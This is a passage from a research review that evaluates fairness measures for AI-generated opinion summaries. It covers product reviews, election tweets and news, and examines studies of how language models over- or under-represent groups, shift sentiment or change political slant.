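| Model | Rank by Equal Coverage | Rank by the proportional measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3 | 2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 6 | 13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 13 | 11 |

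The two rankings of the thirteen models are somewhat similar, with a correlation of about 0.4. Claude 3 Sonnet does well on both measures and Mistral 7B does badly on both. But someone choosing a model would pick Gemma by one measure and GPT-3.5 by the other.

For individual summaries, the agreement between the two measures almost disappears. Li and colleagues calculated the correlation for four models on five datasets, and 17 of the 20 results were between −0.1 and 0.1. Some disagreement is expected, since the measures define fairness differently. But a summary that ignores one side should score badly on both, so correlations this close to zero suggest that at least one of the measures is also very noisy.

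### What a measure would report if it ignored the summary

*REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) uses the BARTScore version of the share-based measures to test prompts that ask for balance. Its political data consist of 900 sets of 30 election tweets. A third of the sets are balanced between Democrats and Republicans, a third are 75% Democratic and a third are 75% Republican. These fixed proportions let us calculate what the scores would be if the measure returned 50/50 for every summary.

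On the balanced sets, a 50/50 summary matches the input, so neither group has a shortfall. On the uneven sets, the majority needs at least 0.8 × 75% = 60% of the summary but gets 50%, so every summary is unfair. BUR is therefore 66.67%. The majority's shortfall is 25 percentage points and the minority's is zero, which gives a UER of 12.5 on the uneven sets and 8.33 overall. With two groups, second-order fairness has the same values. The calculation is this report's own and does not appear in the paper.

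| Score (%) | If every summary came out at 50/50 | Reported for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| BUR | 66.67 | 66.67 |
| UER | 8.33 | 8.65 |
| Second-order fairness | 8.33 | 8.42 |

The match is very close, and not only for GPT-4o. With the same plain prompt, all five models in the study, from Llama 3.1 8B upwards, had a BUR between 66.4 and 66.7 and a UER between 8.5 and 8.8.

One possible explanation is that the models really give both sides equal space regardless of the mix, and the other is that the measure barely responds to the summary. In either case, the measure counts the majority as under-represented. The two-thirds of summaries labelled "unfair" would then reflect minorities getting more than their share, although a reader who sees that figure will probably assume that minorities were neglected.

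Other evidence partly supports the second explanation. Zhang and colleagues report the area under the tolerance curve for eight models on the Supreme Court transcripts. With word matching, Alpaca scores 37 and the other seven score between 24 and 28. BERTScore also puts Alpaca well behind the others. With BARTScore, all eight fall between 40.7 and 42.3. Part of the reason may be how BARTScore works. The two sides' raw scores must differ by about 0.11 to produce a 75/25 split, and three times as many tweets need not make the summary that much more probable. BARTScore did respond to the artificial all-male summaries, but it may be too insensitive for ordinary ones.

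REFER also scores the same summaries with a classifier that labels each sentence as Democratic or Republican. With two labels, this score is the gap between a side's share of the input and its share of the summary. For GPT-4o with the plain prompt, the gap was 0.33 on the balanced sets, 0.55 on the mostly Republican ones and 0.10 on the mostly Democratic ones. When Democrats wrote 25% of the tweets, a gap of 0.55 means that the classifier labelled about 80% of the summary Democratic. The other two gaps fit a similar share. The two measures can't both describe how the summaries divided their space, because whatever the mix of tweets, one implies that each side got about half of the summary and the other that Democrats got about four-fifths.

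### Labels and groups

The classifier may be the less reliable of the two. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, trained it on election tweets, leaving out the neutral ones. It labelled 92% of unseen tweets correctly, but they then applied it to sentences from summaries, after another language model had split them into simple statements. Tweets by campaigners are blunt, whereas summaries contain many sentences such as "Opinions on the candidates differ", which a classifier with two labels must call left or right. Its accuracy on tweets doesn't show how well it labels such sentences. The training set had about twice as many right-leaning tweets as left-leaning ones, so a bias towards the more common label would not explain the Democratic tilt.

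Wrong labels on the sources also distort the scores. Zhang and colleagues illustrate an unfair summary with eight Yelp reviews of a Mexican restaurant, of which a sentiment program labelled seven positive and one negative. One of the "positive" reviews complains about slow service and a soggy, tasteless quesadilla, and says that the rest of the food was "far from good". Zhang and colleagues fault the human-written summary for ignoring the negative reviews, but it calls the food other than the chips and salsa "average at best". That represents this reviewer's opinion reasonably well, so the summary would look fairer if the review were labelled correctly.

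Even accurate labels can be too coarse. In MITweet, annotators had judged each tweet on several political questions, and Li and colleagues labelled it "left" or "right" according to its position on most of them. A tweet that is left-wing on economics and right-wing on one other issue may simply be labelled "left", which hides the disagreement. Measures that compare groups can't detect when a summary represents only the most typical members of each group. This matters in practice because *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that models represented people with unusual reasons less well than others on the same side.

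Human evaluators can look for such differences if asked. *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (2024) includes a rating called "Consensus", which measures whether a summary of one political side's documents conveys how much those documents agree. None of the fairness scores discussed so far has an equivalent.

The measures also miss slanted wording. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi concede that their measures of news summaries work on proportions and can't assess loaded words or framing. A summary could give left-leaning and right-leaning articles equal space while writing that one side "explained" and the other "claimed". The researchers therefore call a good score "necessary but not sufficient" for fairness. It may not even be necessary, since the hotel summary that used the words "most" and "one guest" would fail a test of proportions.

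### Language models as judges

Researchers increasingly use language models to grade summaries, because a model can both count and interpret wording. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tests this practice with DeliberationBank, a dataset of opinions and ratings from 7,500 people in the United States. Of these, 3,000 each answered one of ten questions, on subjects such as tariffs and tipping. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote 750 summaries of the answers. The other 4,500 each wrote their own opinion on one question, then rated a summary for how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. They also compared it with a second summary.

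Language models then received the same opinions, summaries and guidelines as the human raters. Their scores never correlated above 0.4 with the human scores. On how well a summary represented the rater's opinion, the better models reached about 0.30 to 0.35, and the smallest did much worse. It is hard to say how bad this is. Only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary, so nobody knows how much two people with the same opinion might disagree.

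A much smaller model, DeliberationJudge, did better after training on 3,600 of the human ratings. Its scores had an average correlation of about 0.48 with the remaining ratings. Part of its advantage came from having seen examples. When GPT-5 got five rated examples in its prompt, its correlation on representativeness rose to 0.42, against 0.50 for DeliberationJudge. On informativeness, though, GPT-5 reached only 0.12, against 0.45 for DeliberationJudge.

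The figure of 0.48 probably overstates how well the trained judge performs. Six people had rated each summary, and the ratings were split at random into training and test data, so nearly every summary in the test had also appeared in training with someone else's rating. The judge could have learned which summaries people liked. On two questions that were not in the training data, its correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.20 on representativeness and from 0.44 to 0.05 on informativeness. The judge also has to rank summarising models. Its ranking of the five models on representativeness had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking, which is weak evidence because there were so few models.

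*Information Satisfaction* (2026) also found that automatic scores agree poorly with people's judgements, though it asked individual readers how well a summary met their needs, not whether it was fair between groups. Agreement was close to chance for standard measures, including BERTScore, with an average alpha of 0.05. For two language models acting as judges, Prometheus-7B and Llama 3.3 70B, alpha was slightly below zero, even when the prompt described the reader. Both models are well behind the best of 2026, so the result may not hold for stronger ones.

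Some researchers have tested narrower measures instead. For *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025), five graduate students each highlighted excerpts in ten documents, as a human standard for testing measures of coverage and faithfulness. *FactSim* (2026) breaks reviews and summaries into short pairs such as "price, affordable", checks which pairs match, and reports a high correlation with human judgement. In one example, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote that reviewers recommended a pendant, though no review had said so. The model had inferred it from their general tone. FactSim flags this claim, which a count of positive and negative sentences would miss.

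Checks like these show whether a measure can find a source's points in a summary, but not whether it can judge the balance between groups. *AutoJourn* (2026), which presents a system that summarises the arguments for and against a position in the news, has to judge both the points and the balance. It reports that no established benchmark exists for summaries that must preserve several stances, and it also uses a language model as the judge.

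## Do summaries of product reviews favour some reviewers?

Summaries of product reviews often underrepresent some reviewers, but not always the same ones. Language models tend to favour the majority opinion, and in tests they did so more strongly when most reviewers were unhappy. There is less evidence from real shopping and travel sites, and it is mixed.

Zhang and colleagues found that about 75% of GPT-4's summaries of Amazon reviews and 39% of its summaries of Yelp reviews were unfair by BUR. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rates were almost the same. Across models, the rates ranged from 74% to 84% on Amazon and from 36% to 46% on Yelp. Llama 2 13B was the fairest on both, and PaLM 2 was the least fair.

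The Amazon figure sounds worse than it is because each star rating counts as a separate group. A summary can fail by giving too much space to four-star reviews and too little to five-star ones, which few shoppers would mind. The Yelp reviews have only three groups. GPT-4's average shortfall (UER) was 5.5 on Amazon and 3.7 on Yelp, so about 27% of a typical Amazon summary, but only 11% of a Yelp one, would have to move between groups to match the input. Some of that difference also comes from the grouping, since dividing reviewers more finely can only reveal more mismatch. Neither score shows whether happy or unhappy reviewers were underrepresented.

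### Are human summaries any fairer?

Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries with ones that people had written for an earlier dataset. On the Amazon reviews, word matching classed 95% of the human summaries and 68% of the model's as unfair. With BERTScore, the figures were 95% and 77%. With BARTScore, they were 92% and 93%, a difference of about one summary in sixty. On Yelp, the human summaries also did worse by two methods and slightly better by BARTScore.

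Zhang and colleagues conclude that the human summaries were less fair than the model's. They are probably right about these summaries, but some of the figures look wrong. The human Amazon summaries have the same BUR and UER under word matching as under BERTScore, which is odd because the two methods disagree nearly everywhere else. On Yelp, word matching gives the human summaries a UER of 26.4, but the published formula allows a maximum of about 25 for three groups when 32% of the summaries pass BUR's test.

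Even if the figures are correct, they show only that one set of human summaries was a poor example of proportional representation. Nobody had asked the writers to match the mix of opinions, and a careful writer might reasonably leave out the one neutral reviewer. The comparison matters mainly for testing models, because scoring a model by its resemblance to these summaries would not reward fairness.

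### Praise or complaints?

Li and colleagues found that all thirteen language models they tested gave negative Amazon reviews more coverage than average. Eleven of the models covered positive reviews least, and the other two covered neutral reviews least. COOP, an older system, favoured positive reviews instead.

The models favoured some groups of reviews only slightly. Their Coverage Parity scores ranged from 0.008 for Llama 2 70B to 0.022 for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, so the average group's coverage differed from the average for all reviews by one or two percentage points. COOP scored 0.048. Li and colleagues estimated that the most biased summaries possible would score 0.141.

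The language models' individual summaries were more lopsided, with average Equal Coverage scores between 0.068 and 0.088. COOP scored 0.146. Sentences picked at random from the reviews scored 0.062, which was fairer than any of the language models. This comparison favours the random sentences, though, because Equal Coverage does not penalise low coverage, and a sentence copied from one review may have no support in the other seven.

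Whether summaries favour negative or positive reviews depends heavily on the mix of reviews. Li and colleagues grouped the products in their test set by their most common kind of review and published the results for six models. The table shows how many percentage points the coverage of negative and positive reviews was above or below the average for all reviews.

| Model | Mostly negative input: negative reviews | Mostly negative input: positive reviews | Mostly positive input: negative reviews | Mostly positive input: positive reviews |
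|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +4.0 | −6.7 | +1.9 | −0.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | +2.3 | −3.4 | −4.9 | +1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.1 | −7.7 | −1.1 | +0.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +2.8 | −4.7 | −1.0 | +0.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +4.2 | −7.6 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +3.8 | −6.5 | −2.9 | +1.4 |

When most reviews were negative, all six models favoured the negative ones, by 6 to 12 points. When most were positive, five of the six favoured the positive ones, but usually by much less. For Gemma 2 27B, the gap shrank from 11.8 points to 0.9. The sixth model, GPT-3.5, still favoured the negative ones. Only Llama 2 70B favoured the majority by about the same amount in both cases, roughly 6 points.

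Because the mix of reviews matters so much, Li and colleagues used a stratified test set, with equal numbers of products dominated by negative, neutral and positive reviews. This makes the comparison between models fair, but most products on sale have mainly positive reviews, whereas only a third of those in the test did. Li and colleagues advise shoppers to bear in mind that summaries may over-represent negative reviews. However, their own table suggests that five of the six models do the reverse for well-liked products, giving the few unhappy buyers slightly less coverage than everyone else, which would matter to a shopper looking for possible faults.

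Marozzo and Iannicelli (2026), in *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*, are also concerned that models give too much weight to majority views. They address this by choosing which reviews to give the model. Classifiers first label each review by sentiment, emotion and topic. In the simplest version, a program then calculates how many reviews of each kind a small sample needs to match the whole collection. It goes through the reviews in order of relevance and adds each one unless that would exceed one of the targets.

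A sample chosen this way should contain about the right proportion of complaints, but it may miss the rarest ones. The program scores a review's relevance by how often it uses words from the main topics, so a complaint about an unusual problem is likely to rank low. Marozzo and Iannicelli report better coverage and balance than with ordinary prompting. But they judge the summaries by the topics covered and by overall similarity in meaning, and chose not to use the fairness measures that compare groups.

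### When a summary changes what a reviewer thought

A summary can also misstate a review that it includes. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measures how often summaries misstate a text's sentiment. Each input was a single review or interview, so the study can't show whether a model favours some reviewers over others.

In the first version of *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), four models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. GPT-4o mini then labelled every original and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted how often a summary's label differed from its original's.

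To test whether summaries favoured the opening, they cut each original into thirds and used a program to compare the meaning of each third with that of the summary. They counted a summary as favouring the opening if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

Across all four models, with reviews and interviews combined, the sentiment changed in an average of 21.86% of cases and the summary leaned on the opening in 5.94%. The published version added Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 27B, which raised the averages to 26.42% and 10.12%. Alessa and colleagues gave separate figures for the two new models in their replies to peer reviewers.

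| Model | Sentiment changed: reviews | Sentiment changed: interviews | Leaned on opening: reviews | Leaned on opening: interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

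For reviews alone, the six models average about 22% for changing the sentiment and 12% for relying on the opening. The two added models are newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo but did worse on every measure, so these results give no sign that the problem was fading. All six models are small or old by 2026 standards.

Labelling errors could account for a good part of the 22%. Alessa and colleagues checked GPT-4o mini on 500 Amazon reviews, and its labels matched the star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of reviews and 8% of summaries independently, about 15% of the pairs would get different labels even if every summary were perfect. That is roughly the rate reported for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the two Llama models. The true effect is probably smaller, because a review and its summary are often hard to classify in the same way, and because star ratings don't always match what people write.

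The paper's own example shows the difficulty of relying on sentiment labels. A buyer likes a Samsung tablet's apps and wallpapers but complains about its storage, battery and speakers, and is returning it. GPT-4o mini labelled the review neutral but labelled GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary of it negative. The summary mentions the customisation, the apps, the faults and the return, and seems a fair account of a disappointed buyer's review. The neutral label for the original is doubtful.

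Most summaries that changed a review's sentiment made it neutral. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 7.4% of all summaries turned a positive review neutral, 3.9% turned a negative one neutral, and 1.6% reversed the reviewer's verdict. Phi-3 mini had the most reversals, at 4%. Alessa and colleagues infer that models play down praise, because the change from positive to neutral was the most common. But it may have been the most common only because most of the reviews were positive. The percentages are of all reviews together, so they don't show whether positive reviews were more likely to change than negative ones.

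The reviews were also unusually long. The first version of the paper describes them as a random sample, but Alessa and colleagues say in their replies to the peer reviewers that they took the 1,000 longest. These averaged about 2,180 tokens (the word pieces that models read), or well over a thousand words, compared with 40 words in Li and colleagues' data. A long review has more room for mixed feelings, and for an opening that a summary can rely on.

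The measure of how heavily a summary relies on the opening also has problems. The threshold of 0.05 is arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge, and the score ignores the final third. Many reviewers also begin with their verdict, so a good summary of their reviews should resemble the opening. One peer reviewer objected that the study has no human summaries, so we cannot tell whether a person would have done better. Alessa and colleagues replied that people could not summarise reviews on this scale anyway, so what matters is whether the models' errors are acceptable.

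### Do altered summaries change what people buy?

The study's reviewers also objected that it had not shown any effect on readers, so Alessa and colleagues ran an experiment. Seventy people read about products such as headsets, headlamps and radios and said whether they would buy them. Some read the original reviews, which were neutral or negative. Others read summaries that a model had wrongly made positive. People said they would buy the product in about 84% of cases after reading a summary and in about 52% after reading an original review. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

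The published paper describes this as people being 32% more likely to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%. More importantly, the researchers picked examples with extreme changes, so the gap is not the effect of reading a typical summary. UC San Diego's announcement, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, explains this further down, but its opening gives the impression that the summaries were typical. In the first version's data, only about 4% of summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive.

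The experiment shows that a misleading summary can change a stated decision by a lot. It is weak evidence about shops, where customers can also see the star rating and one summary condenses many reviews. Participants also spent no real money, and half of them said they would buy a product after a lukewarm or bad review, which suggests that they were not being very cautious.

### Summaries on shopping and travel sites

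Amazon began showing AI-written summaries of its reviews in August 2023, and by December sellers were complaining about them. According to The Star's *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales* (2023), Bloomberg examined dozens of the summaries and found that some mentioned critical feedback, some left it out and some exaggerated it. PYMNTS relays one example from the investigation, a board game rated 4.7 stars. Its three-sentence summary said that some customers had "mixed opinions on ease of use", though only 1% of reviews criticised the game on that point.

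That sentence is literally true, and it meets a standard that requires every view to appear. By the proportional standard it is a gross exaggeration, and readers can't tell whether "some customers" means 1% or 30%. Modern Distribution Management's *Amazon's AI is Writing Misleading Product Reviews* reports that Amazon told Bloomberg that it had heard "very few concerns" and that its own analysis had found increased sales. Higher sales are not evidence of accuracy, because an overly positive summary would presumably raise sales too.

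A larger study of a different site found the opposite tilt, with summaries more positive than the reviews. Quan and Shen (2026), in *Soft Deception by Design*, collected TripAdvisor's AI summaries for 905 hotels in 21 US cities in November 2025, along with 96,630 reviews from the preceding year. They scored the sentiment of each text from −1 to +1 with VADER, which uses a dictionary of positive and negative words. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was widest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews, where travellers most need a warning.

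Part of this gap probably comes from the scoring. VADER adds up the values of a text's positive and negative words and then compresses the total into a range from −1 to +1, so any text in which praise clearly outweighs criticism scores close to +1. Suppose nine of a hotel's ten reviews score 0.9 and the tenth scores −0.7, for an average of 0.74. A summary with the same nine-to-one mix of praise and complaint could easily score above 0.9, because VADER scores it as a single, mostly positive text. It would look about as inflated as TripAdvisor's summaries do, even though it represented the reviews proportionally.

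The same effect would make the gap largest where opinions are mixed and smallest where everyone is happy. Quan and Shen found this pattern, with the gap peaking at around 2.5 to 3 stars and almost disappearing at 5. The effect doesn't obviously explain why hotels with few reviews had larger gaps. Quan and Shen list the reliance on VADER and on a single site among the study's limitations. A better test would compare each summary with all of a hotel's reviews joined into one text, or count how many of the complaints each summary keeps.

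The findings for the two sites don't necessarily conflict with each other or with the laboratory tests. The sites may use different models and instructions, and the studies measure different things. Coverage depends on whether the summary mentions a complaint, while VADER's score depends on how strongly the summary words it. A summary that says "a few guests felt that the rooms could be cleaner" covers the guests who found the rooms filthy, but makes the hotel sound better than they did.

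Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's summaries also give too much weight to fake reviews. The system looks for themes that many reviews share. Fake reviews resemble one another more than genuine ones do, so they create shared themes and have more influence on how the summary describes those themes. Nobody outside Amazon knows for certain which reviews are fake, so Zhai and Ching compare products that are more and less likely to have them, using signs such as whether Amazon is the seller. This evidence is indirect, because the products may also differ in other ways.

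Amazon said at launch that its summaries drew only on reviews from verified purchases (Fortune, 2023). That rule excludes some fake reviews, but not those by people a seller has paid to buy the product and praise it. The fairness measures treat every review as an honest opinion, so a summary that left out the fake praise would count as unfair to happy customers.

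## Do summaries of news and political posts favour some sides?

Language models often favour one political side when they summarise tweets or news, but the favoured side changes with the material. In the widest comparison, all thirteen models gave the most coverage to left-leaning tweets, but ten of them gave the most to right-leaning news articles. These biases are small on average but much larger in individual summaries. In another study, even the best model left out more than 60% of the points on which ten articles about the same event differed.

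### Left-leaning tweets and right-leaning articles

Li and colleagues made this comparison using two collections of tweets and two of news articles. The table shows which groups the models covered most and least, and the range of their Coverage Parity scores, where 0 means no consistent tilt.

| Collection | Most covered | Least covered | Coverage Parity, 13 models | Random sentences | Most biased summaries possible (estimate) |
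|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political tweets (MITweet) | Left (all 13) | Centre (all 13) | 0.003–0.007 | 0.003 | 0.048 |
| Tweets for or against a target (SemEval) | For (all 13) | Against (all 13) | 0.002–0.011 | 0.001 | 0.040 |
| Political news (Article Bias) | Right (10), centre (3) | Left (all 13) | 0.010–0.023 | 0.005 | 0.195 |
| News for or against a claim (News Stance) | Against (all 13) | For (all 13) | 0.002–0.037 | 0.001 | 0.256 |

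On the political tweets, the average group's coverage differed from the overall average by less than one percentage point, whichever model wrote the summaries. The largest gap between sides in the table was in Claude 3 Haiku's summaries of News Stance, where articles denying a claim got about 7 points more coverage than articles supporting it. For Llama 2 70B, the same gap was less than half a point.

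Li and colleagues used resampling to test whether the tilts were statistically significant. With thousands of tweets in each collection, the test can pick up differences too small for a reader to notice. Sentences drawn at random from the political tweets had a tilt of 0.003, the same size as Llama 2 70B's but towards the right. The fact that all thirteen models leaned the same way is more persuasive. But they all summarised the same tweets, and one entailment model scored them all, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than thirteen separate studies would be.

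All thirteen models covered left-leaning articles least in the news summaries, so a general preference for the left can't explain these results. PEGASUS and PRIMERA, the two older summarising systems in the study, also favoured right-leaning articles in this collection, as did the random sentences. Something about the collection, such as its topics or how often each side's articles repeat one another, may therefore partly explain why its summaries favour the right. The random sentences did not favour left-leaning tweets, so that tilt more likely comes from the models.

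The results for supporters and opponents are also reversed between the two collections, but the collections define support differently. In SemEval, a supporter backs a person or cause, such as Hillary Clinton or action on climate change. In News Stance, a supporting article repeats a disputed story and an opposing article denies it, so favouring the opposing articles does not mean favouring a political side. An article that debunks a story usually has to retell it first, so it may support more of the summary than an article that only repeats the story.

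The small averages hide large imbalances in both directions. On News Stance, the models' average Equal Coverage scores ranged from 0.112 to 0.142, so in a typical summary one side's articles had 22 to 28 points more coverage than the other's. These imbalances mostly cancelled out over 300 summaries, but they still affect someone who reads only one.

The favoured side also changed with the mix of articles. Li and colleagues compared inputs in which different political groups were in the majority. On the political news, a group's coverage relative to the average shifted by 2.7 to 6.2 points, depending on the model, which is more than any model's overall tilt. They report that such shifts were statistically significant for most models. The published shifts for News Stance are unreliable because, for every model, they are identical to those for the political tweets, which looks like a copying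 error.

### Election tweets

Zhang and colleagues found far more unfairness in summaries of their two collections of tweets, though they applied the proportional standard. For tweets about the 2016 US election, between 79% (Llama 2 7B) and 87% (Alpaca) of summaries were unfair by BUR, with GPT-4 at 80%. For the Claritin tweets, the rates ranged from 62% to 68%.

The election summaries were probably not much worse than the others. They had to represent three groups (Republican, Democratic and neutral) instead of two, which tends to raise BUR. To match the input, 19% to 26% of the text in the election summaries would have to move between groups, which is similar to the 18% to 21% for the Claritin summaries.

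BUR doesn't show which party was underrepresented, but second-order fairness gives some indication. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was only 0.54 by word matching, so the three groups' average shortfalls were within about a percentage point of one another. This is weak evidence of even-handedness, because word matching credits shared words to every group. The shortfalls could also have evened out simply because each party was the majority about equally often, if that was the case.

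Huang, Fayek and Zhang tested whether older models' summaries favour the left or the right in a 2024 study. They had nine versions of BART, T5 and GPT-2 summarise sets of 20 election tweets in three fixed mixtures, then used their classifier to label each statement in the summaries as left or right. Their score can be converted into the left's share of the summary.

| Left-leaning share of the tweets | Left-leaning share of the summaries, average | Range across nine models |
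|---|---|---|
| 25% | 51% | 45–60% |
| 50% | 55% | 50–64% |
| 75% | 72% | 63–79% |

A right-wing majority lost about 26 points, while a left-wing majority lost only 3. If the models had simply pulled every mixture towards the middle, both majorities would have lost the same amount. Huang, Fayek and Zhang conclude that the models lean left.

Further training on existing summaries of tweets about COVID-19 and politics made the tilt larger in most cases. After ordinary training, which adjusts all of a model's parameters, BART Large gave the left about 79% of its summaries of evenly mixed tweets, up from 52%. When the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, the figure was 55%.

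The classifier may account for some of the apparent lean, because it also labelled most of GPT-4o's summaries Democratic regardless of the mix of tweets. The models are also several generations old, and the smaller ones were poor at summarising.

### Summaries of balanced news coverage

*When Bigger Isn't Better* tests how thirteen newer, freely downloadable models summarise complete news articles. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi grouped 742 articles into 181 events, each with at least one article from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. They took the political labels from AllSides, which rates outlets rather than individual articles.

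One test used equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, so an even summary would give each side about 33%. The table shows the smallest, a middle-sized and the largest model of each family.

| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 41.4% | 21.1% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.8% | 18.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.1% | 9.3% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3 1B | 30.7% | 19.9% | 49.5% |
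| Llama 3 8B | 39.2% | 6.8% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.2% | 5.3% | 56.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 54.1% | 6.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.0% | 8.2% | 47.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 26.6% | 22.3% | 51.1% |

The right had the largest share with ten of the thirteen models, which fits Li and colleagues' result for news. But the two studies are not fully independent, because the classifier that labelled these summaries was trained on the same set of articles that Li and colleagues used to build their political news collection.

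The studies disagree about the centre. In this study it had the smallest share with every model, whereas three of Li and colleagues' models covered centrist articles most. Both results could be right, because this study classified the sentences in the summaries, while Li and colleagues measured which articles the summaries covered. A centrist article may report a Republican's criticism and a Democrat's reply. A summary that repeats both has drawn on the centrist article, but the classifier may label one sentence right and the other left. Running the classifier on the articles' sentences would show how many it labels centrist before any model has summarised them.

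Huang, Maab and Yamagishi conclude that middle-sized models are usually the fairest. They plot five scores for each model as a shape on a chart and compare the areas of the shapes. The area depends partly on the order in which the scores are arranged, so it is a poor basis for a ranking. The balanced test doesn't show the same pattern, since the smallest Gemma and Llama models and the largest Qwen model had the most even shares in their families. A safer conclusion is that a larger model doesn't guarantee a more balanced summary.

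Other studies find that news summaries lean left. In *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral*, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024) used 20,344 articles on abortion, gun control, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. They report that several well-known models consistently favoured the Democrats. By their measure of polarisation, the largest differences were 9.49% on gun control and 6.14% on healthcare. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi cite this work as agreeing with theirs. Both studies find that summaries aren't neutral, but most of the models Huang and colleagues tested leaned the other way.

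*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) asks Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT models for neutral summaries of 1,018 centrist reports on political events, then compares each summary's meaning with that of left-leaning and right-leaning articles on the same event. The models differed more than chance would explain in how closely their summaries resembled each side's articles, but the choice of model accounted for only about 6% of the variation (calculated from the published test statistic). One limit of the design is that an accurate summary will resemble the left's coverage more than the right's if the centrist report already does.

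### What the articles disagree about

Political labels miss many of the differences between news reports. For example, two centrist newspapers can disagree about why a company cut its prices. Huang, Laban and colleagues therefore built DiverseSumm, the dataset used in *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, around questions that news articles answer differently.

The researchers collected stories from Google News, mostly from March 2023. For each story, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 20 questions based on several representative articles, then searched every article for answers. Another program grouped answers with the same meaning. The researchers kept a question only if at least 30% of the articles answered it and the answers differed. Finally, people checked the questions and answers. In a trial on ten stories, only 19 of the 200 questions met both conditions, and an earlier version of the method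 had produced just 10.

The finished dataset has 245 stories with ten articles each. A story has about 2.5 questions on average, and each question has about 3.4 different answers. One question is what insulin prices mean for the healthcare system. In some articles the answer was that a legal cap on prices would save lives, and in others it was that nothing guaranteed companies would keep putting people before profits.

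Human evaluators checked which of these answers appeared in each summary, and whether each sentence of the summary was true to the articles.

| Model (2023 versions) | Answers covered | Sentences true to the articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.6% | 95.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 16K | 35.7% | 98.4% |
| LongChat 7B 16K | 30.0% | 92.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 13.4% | 78.4% |

The two GPT models rarely invented anything, but they left out nearly two-thirds of the answers. Each story had about eight or nine answers, and a typical summary contained three. The articles were too long for the version of GPT-4 that the researchers used, so it first had to pick five sentences from each article and then summarise those. Some answers were lost before it began the summary. GPT-3.5 Turbo could read all ten articles at once but did no better.

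Huang, Laban and colleagues, using GPT-4 as the judge, found that models were more likely to include an answer if more articles gave it, so a view that appears in only one or two articles is the most likely to be left out. The models also did better on questions of "why" and "where" than on "how" and "what", which more often require connecting several events. In its summary of the insulin story, GPT-3.5 Turbo reported price cuts of 70% to 78% and some critics' doubts, but covered few of the answers about the wider consequences.

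The summaries left out a lot, but the scores don't show how much a good summary should include. The researchers didn't measure how many of the answers a human writer would cover. Some answers differ without conflicting, so a short summary could reasonably leave a few of those out. But the prompts asked for diverse information, so the models weren't omitting it for lack of instructions. All four models are from 2023, and later models can read far more text at once, so their scores may well be higher.

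### Changing an author's position

A summary can also shift the politics of the article it covers. In *P³SUM*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested six models, including text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on 500 news articles. A classifier labelled each article and its summary as left, centre or right. The two labels differed for more than half of the summaries, and around a quarter of all summaries moved to one of the political extremes.

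The human-written summaries that came with the datasets did no better. Their labels differed from the article's in 57% of cases for CNN and Daily Mail articles, and in about 61% for XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. In XSum, the classifier labelled the article left-wing and the summary right-wing in 38% of cases, and the reverse in 5%. This is probably because the classifier is unreliable on very short texts, not because the BBC's summaries shifted so many articles to the right. The XSum labels matched in only about 40% of cases, and labels picked at random from the three options would match in a third.

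Liu and colleagues also built a system to prevent these shifts. It starts from random noise and refines the whole summary in many small steps. At each step, a political classifier checks the draft, and the program adjusts it towards the article's original label. The finished summaries kept the label in 54% to 55% of cases, compared with 49% to 54% for the best of the other systems on each dataset. The classifier that guided the system came from the same work as the evaluator, which should have helped the system's score. Nearly half of the labels still changed, which may reflect classification errors as much as real shifts in the summaries.

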